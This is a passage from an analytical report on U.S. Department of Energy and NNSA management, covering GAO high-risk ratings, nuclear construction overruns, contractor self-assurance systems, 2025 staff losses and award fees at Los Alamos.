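GAO had also lost confidence in DOE's plans. The department issued an action plan in 2008 and found six more barriers to improvement in 2010. In 2011 it declared that it had dealt with most of the root causes, but in December 2014 it produced a draft with 21 new recommendations. GAO suspected that DOE had not found the root causes, because it kept announcing fixes, declaring them successful and then announcing more.

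The table shows how the ratings have changed. The 2017 and 2019 ratings come from GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract and Project Management*.

| Edition | Criteria met | Criteria not fully met |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Three, including progress | Two |
| 2015 | Leadership | Action plan partially met; capacity, monitoring and progress not met |
| 2017 | Leadership | Action plan and monitoring partially met; capacity and progress not met |
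| 2019 | Leadership | Action plan, monitoring and progress partially met; capacity not met |
| 2023 | Leadership | The other four partially met |
| 2025 | Leadership | The other four partially met |

The combined rating for 2025 does not show that NNSA met only the leadership criterion, while the cleanup office also met those for its action plan and monitoring. GAO wrote that it might be able to remove the cleanup office from the list once the office had dealt with its staffing problems. But the office's staff fell by a third between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, from 1,272 to 856, and 45 percent of its positions were vacant, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026).

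### What NNSA's buildings cost

GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on NNSA. It covers 28 construction and equipment projects, each estimated to cost at least $100 million, with a combined estimated cost of more than $30 billion. Sixteen of them had an approved baseline, the cost and completion date NNSA commits to before construction starts. By June 2025, these 16 projects were a combined $4.8 billion, or about a third, over their original baselines and a combined 30 years late. In 2023, when the group of projects was slightly different, the totals were $2.1 billion and nine years.

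The 30 years is the sum of delays on separate projects, many of which run at the same time. Two buildings in the Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12, each about six years late, account for about 12 of those years and $3.8 billion of the overrun. The other 14 projects were about 12 percent over their combined baselines. That figure may be too low, because three of the projects had only just begun to report performance and NNSA was revising the baselines of several others.

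The Uranium Processing Facility will replace an existing building at Y-12 and supply enriched uranium for weapons and the Navy. In 2004 the top of its estimated cost range was $1.1 billion. By June 2012 it was $6.5 billion, even though DOE had put off significant parts of the original work. GAO found that inaccurate assumptions in the estimates were the main reason for the increase. The planned building was also too low for its equipment, and DOE estimated that raising the roof by 13 feet would add $540 million. In 2014 DOE proposed three smaller buildings instead, within the same $6.5 billion limit.

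Three parts of the redesigned facility later received baselines totaling about $6.1 billion. In December 2024 DOE approved new baselines for the two largest buildings, which raised the expected cost of the three parts to about $9.9 billion. The facility should be operating in 2034. Until then, workers must keep using the old building, and GAO found in September 2025 that NNSA had no comprehensive plan for keeping it safe that long.

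In its documents, NNSA blames the latest increase on the operator's poor forecasts of cost and schedule, and on changes of plan so frequent that they masked how badly the work was going. The operator had also failed to write incentives or penalties into important subcontracts, and deliveries came late. NNSA had an interest in blaming someone else, but by its own account its officials were slow to see through the operator's reports. By July 2025 NNSA had made 19 of 20 planned corrections, but independent reviewers still had significant concerns about how the project measured completed work against its budget.

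The $4.8 billion excludes cost growth that occurred before a project received a baseline, such as the Uranium Processing Facility's rise from $1.1 billion to about $6 billion. It also excludes 12 projects that had no baseline in June 2025. One is the main building of a plant at Savannah River for making plutonium pits. NNSA first estimated that the building would cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion, but its budget request for fiscal year 2026 indicated that the cost could exceed $22 billion. That increase alone would be more than twice the overrun GAO counted for the other 16 projects.

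These data also raise doubts about GAO's 2013 decision to leave out projects below $750 million. Ten of the 16 projects had baselines under that limit, and six of those ten had overrun by more than 20 percent. The Calciner project at Y-12, with a baseline of $108 million, had almost doubled in cost. GAO found that most of NNSA's small construction projects met their cost targets, but the agency's difficulties still seem to begin well below $750 million. The 2025 entry again discusses projects of $100 million or more.

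### Why the projects overran

DOE's failure to control an operator explains much of the recent cost increase at the Uranium Processing Facility. Its handling of subcontracts showed a similar failure. GAO found that DOE and NNSA had not made sure that contractors audited more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs, some of which were so old that the government could no longer recover improper charges.

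Some projects were in trouble because their baselines were wrong from the start. At the Nevada test site, NNSA is building laboratory space and other infrastructure for experiments on plutonium. The project's cost rose by 48 percent, partly because the original baseline relied on inaccurate estimates for materials and subcontracts. Closer supervision during construction could not have corrected those estimates. The operator usually prepares such estimates, but federal officials approve them. In 2014, GAO found that DOE's rules for estimating costs generally did not follow best practices.

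NNSA also changes its requirements. In April 2024 it adopted a new strategy for producing 30 plutonium pits a year at Los Alamos by December 2028, and moved equipment between three projects to fit it. One of the three now has to install 92 percent more items than NNSA first estimated. At Savannah River, the estimated cost of a training center rose from $370 million to more than $2 billion after NNSA decided that the center's equipment should replicate what workers would use in the pit plant. NNSA withdrew some of those requirements in August 2025, which reduced the cost significantly. Officials also complained about the contractor's performance on the training center, but even an operator that did exactly what NNSA asked would have overrun the first estimate. GAO also found that changed requirements contributed to most of DOE's canceled solicitations and terminated contracts.

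Unstable funding delayed other projects. NNSA put a high explosives plant at Pantex on hold in March 2023 and requested no money for it for fiscal year 2024. Congress provided some anyway, and work resumed that August. Officials said the plant might still finish about four years late because other projects were competing for the same funds. At Y-12, NNSA stopped a uranium recycling project in May 2025 because overruns on other projects at the site had left a gap in its budget. Poor control of one project can therefore leave another short of money later.

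DOE has also had too few people with the right skills. In 2013 a DOE review found that less than 5 percent of its federal staff administered contracts and other commitments worth more than 90 percent of its budget. A 2018 study by the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, found NNSA short of staff in every function. Hiring as many people as the study recommended would have exceeded a limit set by Congress. NNSA was still understaffed in 2025, while its operators had generally met their hiring plans in recent years. A staff shortage makes it harder to catch a bad estimate or a misleading schedule, though nobody can attribute a particular overrun to it.

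GAO does not divide the $4.8 billion among these causes, and prices of equipment and materials also rose, so no one can say how much of the money NNSA lost because it could not control its operators.

Reliable information about a project seems to help, whatever causes its problems. When GAO reviewed five cleanup projects, only one was ahead of schedule and under budget. That project's contractors kept consistent data that officials could use to find problems promptly. Five projects are too few to prove much, but the Mixed Oxide Fuel Fabrication Facility is another example. NNSA was building this plant at Savannah River to dispose of surplus plutonium, and its cost had been rising for years when DOE estimated it at $17.2 billion. GAO judged the estimate reliable, which contributed to DOE's decision in October 2018 to cancel the plant in favor of a potentially cheaper disposal method. In August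 2026 GAO also reported on the operators' own assurance systems.

### What GAO still wants DOE to do

In July 2026 GAO's acting head wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright about recommendations that DOE had not yet carried out. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) counted 270 open recommendations to the department, including 24 priorities, down from 30 in April 2025. DOE had carried out five of the priority recommendations since then, while GAO had removed the priority status from two and added one. DOE had carried out 73 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, close to the government-wide figure of 77 percent, so it does not stand out as resistant to advice.

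One priority, which GAO recommended in January 2023, is a full life-cycle cost estimate for NNSA's ability to produce plutonium pits. NNSA agreed but had taken no action by September 2025, so Congress is paying for projects at two sites without a reliable figure for the cost of the whole program.

GAO had 179 open recommendations related to the high-risk entry in January 2025, compared with 51 in December 2018. The increase may reflect more audits or a broader count rather than worse management at DOE. The examples GAO highlighted in 2025 called for better cost estimates, schedules and workforce plans. None of them would require officials to approve more of an operator's trips, purchases or experiments.

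### More oversight or less?

The high-risk entry can support arguments for more or less oversight. Those who want more can point out that DOE's troubles began with "least interference" and that overruns more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. They can also cite Mark Gaffigan's testimony after the Y-12 break-in that GAO had never seen problems from excessive oversight. Those who want less can reply that DOE added rules for two decades after 1990, yet its largest projects still ran late and over budget.

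GAO's five criteria do not count approvals, inspections or directives, so the entry doesn't measure the amount of oversight, although both arguments use it that way. The ratings therefore can't show whether a project would have gone better with more or less oversight. They also provide little information about security or the quality of research. For example, GAO found that DOE met three of the criteria in February 2013, less than seven months after protesters reached the uranium building at Y-12.

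GAO removed the Office of Science from the entry in 2009, although the office belongs to the same department as NNSA, uses the same kind of contract and relies on operators that know more than its officials do. Contractor operation therefore cannot by itself explain why NNSA has stayed on the list. Outside overseers interviewed by the laboratory commission also ranked the Office of Science first and NNSA last. An agency can evidently manage projects well without NNSA's style of control.

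NNSA might not get the same results by copying the Office of Science. An accelerator is difficult to build, but it does not need the security of a plant that handles weapons-grade uranium. Officials may also have found it easier to leave operators alone because the operators' projects were going well. Some of the management changes that the commission praised, such as reducing the authority of the support centers in about 2012, came after GAO had removed the office from the list, so they cannot explain the removal.

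A better test would compare similar projects under different rules. DOE's streamlining of project approvals, which GAO reviewed in July 2026, may make this comparison possible, because NNSA will be building many of the same kinds of plant with fewer checks from headquarters.

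## Can the government rely on what an operator reports about itself?

When officials approve fewer actions, they depend more on what the operator discovers about its own work and chooses to report. DOE requires its contractors to monitor and report on their own work through a formal contractor assurance system. Evaluations published in 2022, 2024 and 2026 found that contractors mishandled many of the problems they recorded, and that officials had no agreed way to tell a good system from a bad one. The systems still produce useful information, including much of the evidence of their own weaknesses. But someone outside the contractor has to test that information, and DOE has lost many of the people who could do this work since 2025.

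### How an assurance system works

DOE Order 226.1B sets the requirements, although DOE has since removed it from at least one laboratory's contract. According to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), an audit published in August, the order requires every system to have six elements:

1. a method for checking that the system itself works;
2. rigorous and credible self-assessments, which must cover the activities that could do the most harm;
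3. an issues management system, which records problems and ranks them by risk;
4. timely communication with the contracting officer;
5. continuous feedback, so that lessons from one job change how people plan the next;
6. measures and targets, including comparisons with other DOE contractors, industry and research institutions.

The contractor decides how to provide them. It usually has 60 to 180 days after winning the contract to send the contracting officer a description of its system for approval, and it must give notice before making significant changes. The system should cover business functions as well as safety and security.

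Suppose a worker enters a radiation area without a dosimeter, the badge that records exposure. A colleague, a supervisor or one of the contractor's own assessors reports the lapse, the contractor enters it in its issues management system, and managers grade it. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, one contractor's top grade is Level A, which requires an analysis, a plan, corrective action and a follow-up. Level B requires everything except the follow-up. Once the work is done, the contractor closes the issue and keeps a record of what it did.

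Grading matters most, because the grade determines how much the contractor has to do and how closely officials look at the problem. If managers record the missing dosimeter as a suggestion for improvement, nobody has to find out why the worker wasn't wearing one.

### How officials should adjust their checking

Federal overseers should judge a contractor on three kinds of evidence. They follow daily work by joining inspections, sitting in on the contractor's meetings about its problems and reading its trend reports. They assess facilities and programs themselves. They also assess the contractor's assurance system, and can check an area less often or less thoroughly if the system works well there.

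DOE guidance requires a minimum level of oversight, called baseline oversight, however well the contractor performs. Officials should add checks when performance declines or after a specific event such as an accident. At nuclear facilities, they must verify that safety controls work, even if the contractor's system is good. These rules contradict the belief among field officials at Y-12 that they could not test an operator's performance themselves.

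Field offices do most of this work because they know the site. The program office in Washington mainly oversees the field offices and looks for problems that recur across sites. If the contractor misses or plays down a fault, the field office and the program office should therefore each have a chance to catch it.

### How often contractors mishandle problems

In a 2022 review of DOE's safety oversight, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found that officials relied on information from assurance systems without documenting why they thought it reliable, and that they had no consistent criteria for judging the systems. DOE agreed that it should develop new criteria, possibly with numerical thresholds. In January 2026, officials at the headquarters of DOE's cleanup office told GAO that they knew of no concrete steps toward developing them.

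The broadest evidence on how contractors handle problems comes from a 2024 review by DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which examined a representative sample of about 4,000 issues at nine sites and found that contractors had managed 25 percent of them inadequately. Four contractors had labeled hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements, lessons learned or suggestions, and then acted late or not at all. The inspectors concluded that weaknesses like these had often compromised workers' safety and raised the risk of more serious accidents, including fatal ones.

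Only three of the nine sites belonged to the cleanup office, so the problem is not confined to cleanup. Contractors handled three-quarters of the issues adequately, but the sample included only issues that had already been recorded, so the assessment can't show how many problems the contractors never found or never wrote down.

### GAO's audit of three cleanup contractors

GAO looked more closely at three contractors that were cleaning up nuclear waste and contaminated land and buildings, and at the federal offices that oversee them. Two of the contractors worked on laboratory sites, but none ran a laboratory. GAO did not choose them as a representative sample, so their failures don't establish how well laboratory operators' systems work.

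| Site | Contractor | Contract value | Field office's view of the system, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | Central Plateau Cleanup Company | $10 billion | Effective |
| Idaho | Idaho Environmental Coalition | $6.4 billion | Effective |
| Los Alamos | N3B | $2.1 billion | No overall rating |

GAO could not determine how the field offices had reached these views. Their reports did not define an effective system, set criteria for one or give objective evidence for their general conclusions. Order 226.1B does not define effectiveness either, and it lets each program and field office decide how to evaluate it. Because the order was written for the whole department, this finding is more relevant to laboratories than the individual failures are.

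At Hanford, the field office called the system "fully implemented" but also reported that poor planning and conduct of work had forced it to demand a corrective action plan. The contractor later reviewed a sample of 33 issues from its two highest grades, dating from January 2022 to October 2023, and found that it had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of them, or nearly 40 percent. The sample is small, so even if the contractor picked the issues at random, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than half. Even a quarter would be serious for issues that are supposed to get the most careful treatment. Another review found that the contractor's root cause analyses lacked the detail needed to support their conclusions, so some of its corrective actions were inadequate.

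Idaho's field office reported that, according to its contractor's assurance system, people were working safely and complying with all requirements. The same report mentioned a serious violation of the rules for controlling hazardous energy, which protect workers from electricity and other dangerous sources of power. Between June 2024 and February 2025, the contractor then recorded 15 radiological events that put its staff at risk of overexposure. Most happened during routine work, when people did not wear dosimeters or ignored the boundaries of radiation areas. An Idaho official said the case showed how an assurance system can expose a worrying trend. GAO replied that the system could also look ineffective, because 15 events had occurred before anyone identified the trend.

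Both field offices listed significant failures in the same documents in which they declared the systems effective. This is stronger evidence against the ratings than the later events are. Those events do not prove that Idaho's earlier rating was wrong, because its system could have gotten worse after the rating.

The Los Alamos field office was more candid, reporting that N3B lacked effective processes for finding its own significant problems after hiring an outside company to evaluate the contractor's system. N3B's senior managers asked for another independent review in 2023, five years after the company won the contract. The reviewers found that staff were reluctant to enter issues in the system and that managers pressed to have issues graded low. Many employees thought the system got in the way of their work. That year, N3B also discovered a widespread breakdown in training that affected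 three nuclear facilities. Some staff were not properly qualified for their tasks, including handling nuclear materials. The resulting stop-work order delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days.

### What reached headquarters, and what it cost the contractors

In fiscal year 2024, one contractor at Hanford identified 2,734 issues, and the field office tracked 346 for that contractor. Headquarters tracked 24 for all of Hanford's cleanup contractors in 2024 and 2025 combined. It makes sense for headquarters to follow only the most important issues, but officials there could not explain how they had chosen the 24, beyond saying that they wanted a "proper mix."

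Officials at DOE headquarters were not using existing information about problems at the sites. They tracked no issues from Idaho and had not heard of the 15 radiological events there, although the contractor said it had reported them to DOE's noncompliance database and the field office said it had included them in a quarterly report to headquarters. They also did not know about the concerns that two independent reviews had raised at Los Alamos.

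Headquarters also stopped its planned assessments of field offices. It wrote no annual schedule from 2020 to 2023, and it did not carry out the schedules it wrote from 2024 on. Its officials said they had focused on required reviews, such as those before a nuclear facility starts up, and on helping understaffed field offices.

Comparing sites would have been hard even with more effort, because contractors and field offices rank issues on different scales. Idaho's contractor uses five levels and the field office there uses three. At Los Alamos, the contractor uses three and the field office four. In 2022, the Hanford field office made the site's contractors adopt some common terms and measures, and officials there said they could now compare contractors and spot trends.

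GAO found no case in which the cleanup office had used a contract to penalize any of the three contractors for a poor assurance system. In Idaho, the parts of the fee that depended partly on the system were worth $1 million to $5.2 million a year, on a contract averaging about $430 million a year. At Los Alamos, officials deciding the 2023 fee praised improvements in N3B's system the same year the independent reviewers criticized it.

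DOE agreed with GAO's four recommendations. It will define effectiveness and set criteria, decide how to use information from the systems, assess its field offices and write clear expectations into contracts. In 2022 it had also agreed with the safety board about criteria, so its agreement alone is weak evidence that anything will change.

### Why good criteria are hard to write

Cleanup officials told GAO that contractors have an interest in presenting favorable numbers. Officials at one field office had seen a contractor grade an issue lower than they thought it deserved, which spared that contractor an in-depth analysis. They had seen another grade an issue too high and waste effort on it.

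A simple target would probably make this worse. If officials reward a falling number of issues, managers have a reason to discourage staff from reporting them. A target for the number of self-assessments would encourage contractors to do many superficial ones. A rise in reported issues can mean either that the work is getting worse or that people are reporting more honestly, and officials can't tell which from the total alone.

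Better measures would be the share of serious problems that the contractor found before anyone else did, and the share that recurred after the contractor had closed them. Some contractors already send the cleanup office reports with figures on how their issues were found. Headquarters had not used those reports for oversight, but it began asking field offices about them in fiscal year 2026.

People inside the system also disagree about how well it works. In March 2026 the Energy Facility Contractors Group, an organization of more than 140 companies that support DOE's operations, surveyed contractors and officials. Of the contractor staff who responded, 62 percent called their systems effective, while 67 percent of the DOE staff chose "somewhat effective." Both groups wanted clearer expectations and criteria. Only 37 contractor employees (25 percent of those asked) and 24 DOE employees (41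 percent) responded, and the DOE staff were contacts of the group's member companies. The survey therefore can't show what most officials think, but its results match GAO's finding that the two sides lack a common standard.

### What officials can see inside one large contract

Officials face a similar problem with money. NNSA spends more than $20 billion a year through nine management and operating contracts. It has traditionally used a single contract at each site to cover everything from daily operations to the subcontractors who put up new buildings. Officials can see the operator's total spending and demand its records, but the contract may not separate one piece of work from another.

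Since 2014 NNSA has used line items to separate particular goods or services within a larger contract, such as the construction of one building. In a September 2026 report, GAO found that NNSA had made little use of them. Of 21 construction and equipment projects with approved baselines in June 2026, only five had their own line items: two for the Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12, two for the plutonium pit plant at Savannah River and one for a power sources project at Sandia. Officials were considering at least two more.

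NNSA officials and operators' representatives told GAO that line items make purchasing data more transparent. Line items also let NNSA give a large, risky project its own fee plan and performance evaluation, so good work elsewhere on the site does not offset the project's failures in a single overall grade. However, the extra plans and evaluations take work to write and run. GAO accepted that line items do not suit every project but found that NNSA had no clear criteria for deciding when to use them.

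Greater visibility does not by itself keep costs down. The Uranium Processing Facility has line items and still accounts for most of NNSA's recent overruns. The facility is a poor test of whether line items help control costs, though, because NNSA tends to consider them for its most expensive and difficult projects. The facility's overruns might have been even larger without them.

Line items also can't make one operator's figures comparable with another's. In 2019 GAO reported that NNSA's operators divided costs such as labor and materials in their own ways, even when working on the same program. Congress had already told NNSA to set up a common reporting system. GAO found that by July 2025 DOE and NNSA had made progress on 11 of its 19 recommendations about cost reporting, but 17 remained open. An official may therefore have to rework both labs' accounts to find out whether Los Alamos is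 paying too much for something that Livermore also buys.

Outside auditors sometimes find operators' records sound. In March 2026 the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* reported that the operators of Los Alamos and the Kansas City plant generally put their subcontracts in the right categories under federal purchasing rules. The question was narrow, but officials now have more than the operators' word to support those records. But GAO found in September 2025 that no NNSA operator's policy for estimating the cost of fixed-price subcontracts included all the steps needed for a reliable estimate.

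### What an independent check needs

Independent checking depends first on federal staff who understand the work. Almost anyone can count the issues a contractor has closed, but a reviewer needs to know how the work should have gone and what else could have caused the failure to see that the root cause analyses at Hanford did not support their conclusions. Officials without that knowledge can check only whether the paperwork is complete and may end up asking the contractor to explain its own mistakes.

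Some checks also have to come without warning. DOE guidance tells field offices to coordinate their assessments with the contractor's, which avoids duplication but also lets the contractor know when to expect them. Advance notice does little harm to an audit of old invoices, but it would ruin a check on whether people wear dosimeters during routine work, since most would remember to put one on for an inspector. The guards at Y-12 who saw their test questions in advance are a more extreme example. Unannounced tests interrupt work and can be dangerous around armed guards or nuclear material, so officials need to plan them while keeping them secret from the people being tested.

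Outside inspectors are useful because they did not choose the contractor or sign its evaluations. A field office that reports a failing assurance system also admits that its own oversight may have failed. The Office of Enterprise Assessments, the safety board and GAO have less reason to avoid that conclusion, and all three found faults that the cleanup office had not corrected. But they visit only occasionally and cannot replace people on site every day. Headquarters also has to act on what they find, which it did not do with the reviews at Los Alamos.

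Even good inspectors miss much of what workers know. At N3B, staff who hesitated to record problems kept them from both the company and the government. Workers therefore need a way to report problems without going through their managers, and protection if the company retaliates. Part 708 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets contractors' employees at DOE sites complain to the department about retaliation, and anyone can report fraud, waste or abuse to GAO's hotline, FraudNet. But legal protection works mainly after the harm, so a technician who expects to lose a promotion for reporting a missing dosimeter may keep quiet even if a retaliation complaint would eventually succeed.

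### Fewer people to do the checking

DOE lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, over 20 percent, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). Many took the government's deferred resignation offer, which put them on paid leave until they left. DOE was also under a hiring freeze from January to October. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026) that DOE had little control over which skills it lost, because nearly any employee could take the offer. The federation calculated that those who left, not counting NNSA's staff, had 29,792 years of service between them.

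GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that 409 people left the cleanup office in fiscal year 2025, 312 of them through deferred resignation. At the end of the year, the office had 174 general engineers and 179 vacancies for them, and 19 nuclear engineers for 42 posts. The federal office at Hanford lost 37 percent of its staff, or 96 people, including 29 engineers and scientists in critical jobs, according to Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*.

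These vacancy figures depend on how many people the office thinks it needs. The overall vacancy rate is based on a fiscal year 2023 estimate of 1,515 employees, which officials were reassessing in March 2026. A lower estimate would reduce the vacancy rate even if the office added no engineers. The office planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal year 2026, fewer than half the number who had left the year before.

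NNSA's losses were smaller. GAO reported in October 2026 that NNSA's federal staff had fallen 11.9 percent, from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 to 1,755 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. The remaining staff oversee about 70,000 operator employees, roughly 40 each, during NNSA's heaviest workload since the Cold War. NNSA began planning in 2024 to build up its workforce but stopped in response to presidential directives.

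National security jobs were exempt from the hiring freeze, but NNSA hired only 35 people over four quarters while 256 left. These figures come from *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a summary of the GAO report on the blog Bureaucracy Times. The environment, safety and health office shrank from 79 people to 60, and the Los Alamos and Y-12 field offices lost about 18 and 15 percent of their staff.

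There is some direct evidence that the cuts have reduced oversight. Bureaucracy Times reports that NNSA officials told GAO that they had scaled back some oversight, including oversight of nuclear material security, and that the staff responsible for it at one field office had fallen by about 40 percent. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) also reports the reduction. The officials hoped that technology, including AI, would make up for some of the losses, but said too few staff had the expertise to use it and restrictions limited its use in classified settings.

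In 2025 an NNSA spokesperson called the reductions "manageable," according to Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. Marvin Adams, who ran NNSA's weapons programs until that January, worried that understaffing would delay warhead deliveries. Neither prediction is easy to test yet. An office that checks less will find fewer problems, so a year with few reported problems would not show that the cuts were harmless.

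In July 2024, before the staff cuts of 2025, 17 percent of the cleanup office's posts were vacant, and GAO reported that understaffing and poor workforce management had already contributed to delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents. But the cuts did not cause most of the failures GAO found in its August 2026 audit. Headquarters had stopped assessing field offices in 2020, the training breakdown at Los Alamos came to light in 2023, and most of the period covered by Idaho's radiological events fell before the cuts began. More staff would also not have fixed the lack of a definition of an effective system.

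Cleanup officials told GAO that they expect to rely more on contractors' assurance systems because their offices are short-staffed. At the end of fiscal year 2025, 38 percent of positions were vacant at the Idaho field office, 46 percent at Hanford, and 62 percent at Los Alamos, where officials had the most doubts about their contractor's system.

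## Do fees and the threat of replacement discipline an operator?

If officials check less of an operator's work, the operator needs its own reasons to do that work well. DOE relies on two penalties. An operator that performs badly can lose part of its fee, and it can eventually lose the laboratory to another company. DOE has used both at its weapons sites. It can use them to punish neglect and bad management that officials know about, but they are much less effective for technical decisions that officials cannot judge.

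### How an operator gets paid

An operator risks little of its own money on the work because it draws directly from federal accounts to cover the costs DOE reimburses. GAO explained in a 2016 study of DOE's management and operating contracts that operators do not have to send DOE invoices for these costs. Nearly all of them report their costs into DOE's accounts every month.

The fee is the main financial reward for the operator's parent organizations, although some of it pays for things the government won't reimburse, such as scholarships or part of a manager's salary. Unlike an award fee, a fixed fee stays the same however well the operator performs. DOE's cleanup office also uses incentive fees, which rise or fall by a formula that compares actual costs with a target.

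Under some older contracts, a laboratory operator with good ratings also earned extra years, called award terms, up to a total of 20 years. NNSA has moved toward five-year contracts that the government can extend up to five times, by one year each time.

The yearly grade starts with a plan, and in September 2024 the field office and the operator of Los Alamos, Triad National Security, signed one for the coming fiscal year. It set six goals and assigned each a share of the award fee, from 10 percent for science to 35 percent for nuclear weapons work. NNSA (2024) promised feedback twice a year and listed the evidence it would use, including federal assessments and audits as well as Triad's own assurance system and year-end self-assessment. Triad could ask to meet the official who sets the fee, but that official makes the final decision alone.

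### One year at Los Alamos

The table shows Triad's results, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). The last column is the money at risk multiplied by the percentage NNSA awarded.

| Goal | Fee at risk | Rating | Share awarded | Fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $9.96 million | Very Good | 90% | $8.96 million |
| Global nuclear security | $2.85 million | Excellent | 93% | $2.65 million |
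| Science and technology | $2.85 million | Excellent | 98% | $2.79 million |
| Operations, safety and security | $4.27 million | Very Good | 85% | $3.63 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.27 million | Good | 75% | $3.20 million |
| Leadership | $4.27 million | Excellent | 93% | $3.97 million |
| Total | $28.5 million | Very Good | 89% | $25.2 million |

Triad lost a little over $3 million of its award fee. When NNSA awarded the contract in 2018, it estimated that the laboratory would cost about $11.3 billion over the first five years, or roughly $2.3 billion a year. The whole award fee was about 1.3 percent of that yearly figure, and the lost part was about 0.14 percent. The true shares in 2025 were probably smaller, because Los Alamos had taken on much more work making plutonium pits since 2018.

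These percentages understate how much the fee matters to the operator. Triad's parent organizations do not keep the laboratory's budget, so the relevant loss for them is 11 percent of the award fee. But the percentages show that the government can recover little of the cost of a failure by cutting the fee.

The ratings were also generous. NNSA found overruns on many high-priority construction projects and complained of "a lack of urgency and an insufficient institutional response in several cases." It rated this work Good and paid 75 percent of the available fee, the most that federal rules allow for that rating, which left a deduction of about $1.1 million.

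Triad's Excellent rating for leadership is harder to explain, because that goal covers candor and the contractor assurance system, and NNSA criticized Triad on both. It wrote that Triad's efforts to improve the system had not consistently given officials something they could rely on, and that Triad had been slow to tell the field office about drone incursions and some environmental releases. A rating of Good would have cost Triad at least another $770,000.

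Under Triad, the laboratory delivered its first plutonium pit for the stockpile almost three months early and helped NNSA start production of a new bomb, the B61-13, a year ahead of schedule. But workers in the plutonium building kept breaking operating procedures, and weak control of electrical hazards elsewhere led to shocks. From a single grade that combines these successes and failures, the operator's parent organizations learn more about NNSA's priorities than about any particular fault.

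Other operators did about as well. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* gives percentages for seven contracts, all between 89 and 92 percent, so the best operator gained very little over the worst. Even so, each percentage point was worth about half a million dollars at Livermore, where the operator earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million, according to *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, an analysis by the local watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs.

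Savannah River was the exception. Its operator earned about $13 million of a possible $32 million in fees tied to defined milestones, in a year when NNSA said it had underperformed on the plutonium pit plant. This is evidence from only one site, but officials may find it easier to withhold money for a missed milestone than to give a low grade to people they work with every day.

The public can see the grades. A provision of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013, reproduced in Wifcon's *Transparency in Contractor Performance Evaluations by the National Nuclear Security Administration*, directs NNSA to publish its evaluations in a common format as far as it can. The evaluations give less detail about costs. In 2019 GAO recommended that DOE's offices pay more attention in their reviews to how well operators control costs (Barber, 2019, *GAO Finds Energy Department Contractor Reviews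 Need More Cost Data*). The public version of the 2025 evaluation still describes the construction overruns at Los Alamos without giving their size.

### The case for a fixed fee

The Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories wanted DOE to stop using award fees at laboratories. It argued that a good operator runs a laboratory to serve the country, improve its reputation or gain access to talented scientists, and that profit should not be its main motive. A large fee encourages officials to treat the operator as an ordinary contractor. Grading the operator every year also creates paperwork, because both sides have to document everything that could affect the fee.

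The commission's main example was the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which NASA had moved from an incentive fee to a fixed fee about six years earlier. The laboratory's staff said the change had reduced bureaucracy. They still had a strong incentive to do well, because NASA could increase or cut their research funding. The evidence is thin because it comes from people whose performance no longer affected the fee, and the laboratory's director sat on the commission. The commission cited no comparison of the laboratory's work before and after the change.

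The risk of losing future work, which gives the Jet Propulsion Laboratory an incentive to perform, would also be weaker at a weapons laboratory. NASA can assign the next spacecraft to another center, but NNSA has nowhere else to make plutonium pits until it finishes the plant at Savannah River. Cutting pit funding at Los Alamos would mostly hurt NNSA's own program. The commission accepted that incentive fees might suit some production work, which is now a growing share of Los Alamos's work.

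Another reason to keep the award fee is that it gives officials a penalty they can use within a year and adjust to the size of the failure, whereas replacing an operator is slow and drastic. NNSA also has to write down what it wants in the yearly plan. Officials could still write a plan and publish grades under a fixed fee, but an operator's corporate parents might take the grades less seriously.

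The record does not clearly show that operators owned by companies respond to the fee more than those owned by universities and nonprofits, as one might expect if profit were a strong motive. The commission found that the available award fee averaged 1.76 percent of a laboratory's DOE budget. It was 3.17 percent at Los Alamos, where Bechtel and two other companies ran the laboratory with the University of California, and 1.56 percent at Sandia. Los Alamos had a worse safety record than Sandia in those years despite its larger fee. In 2025 Triad, whose three members are all universities or nonprofits, got the lowest of the seven published percentages, while Honeywell's subsidiary in Kansas City got about 92 percent. But making nonnuclear parts is more predictable than handling plutonium, so these ratings are weak evidence of the effect of ownership.

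Cleanup contracts provide some evidence that a different kind of fee can help control costs. In July 2026 GAO reported on 19 large cleanup jobs and found that costs generally grew least where the contractor bore more of the risk, as it does under a fixed price. DOE more often chose arrangements that left the risk with the government. Contractors will usually accept that risk only when they know exactly what the job involves, so some of the jobs where they bore more of it may have been easier to price from the start. GAO also traced more than $500 million of cost growth to requirements that changed after DOE awarded the work. A laboratory operator could not sensibly promise a fixed price for an experiment that nobody has tried.

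### Los Alamos changes operators twice

The competition that Congress ordered in 2004 ended the University of California's time as sole operator of Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Security, a joint company that included the university and Bechtel, took over in 2006 for a higher fee. In 2012 the House wanted to record its view that such competitions had significantly increased operators' fees, though it also considered competition an important way to improve performance and hold operators accountable.

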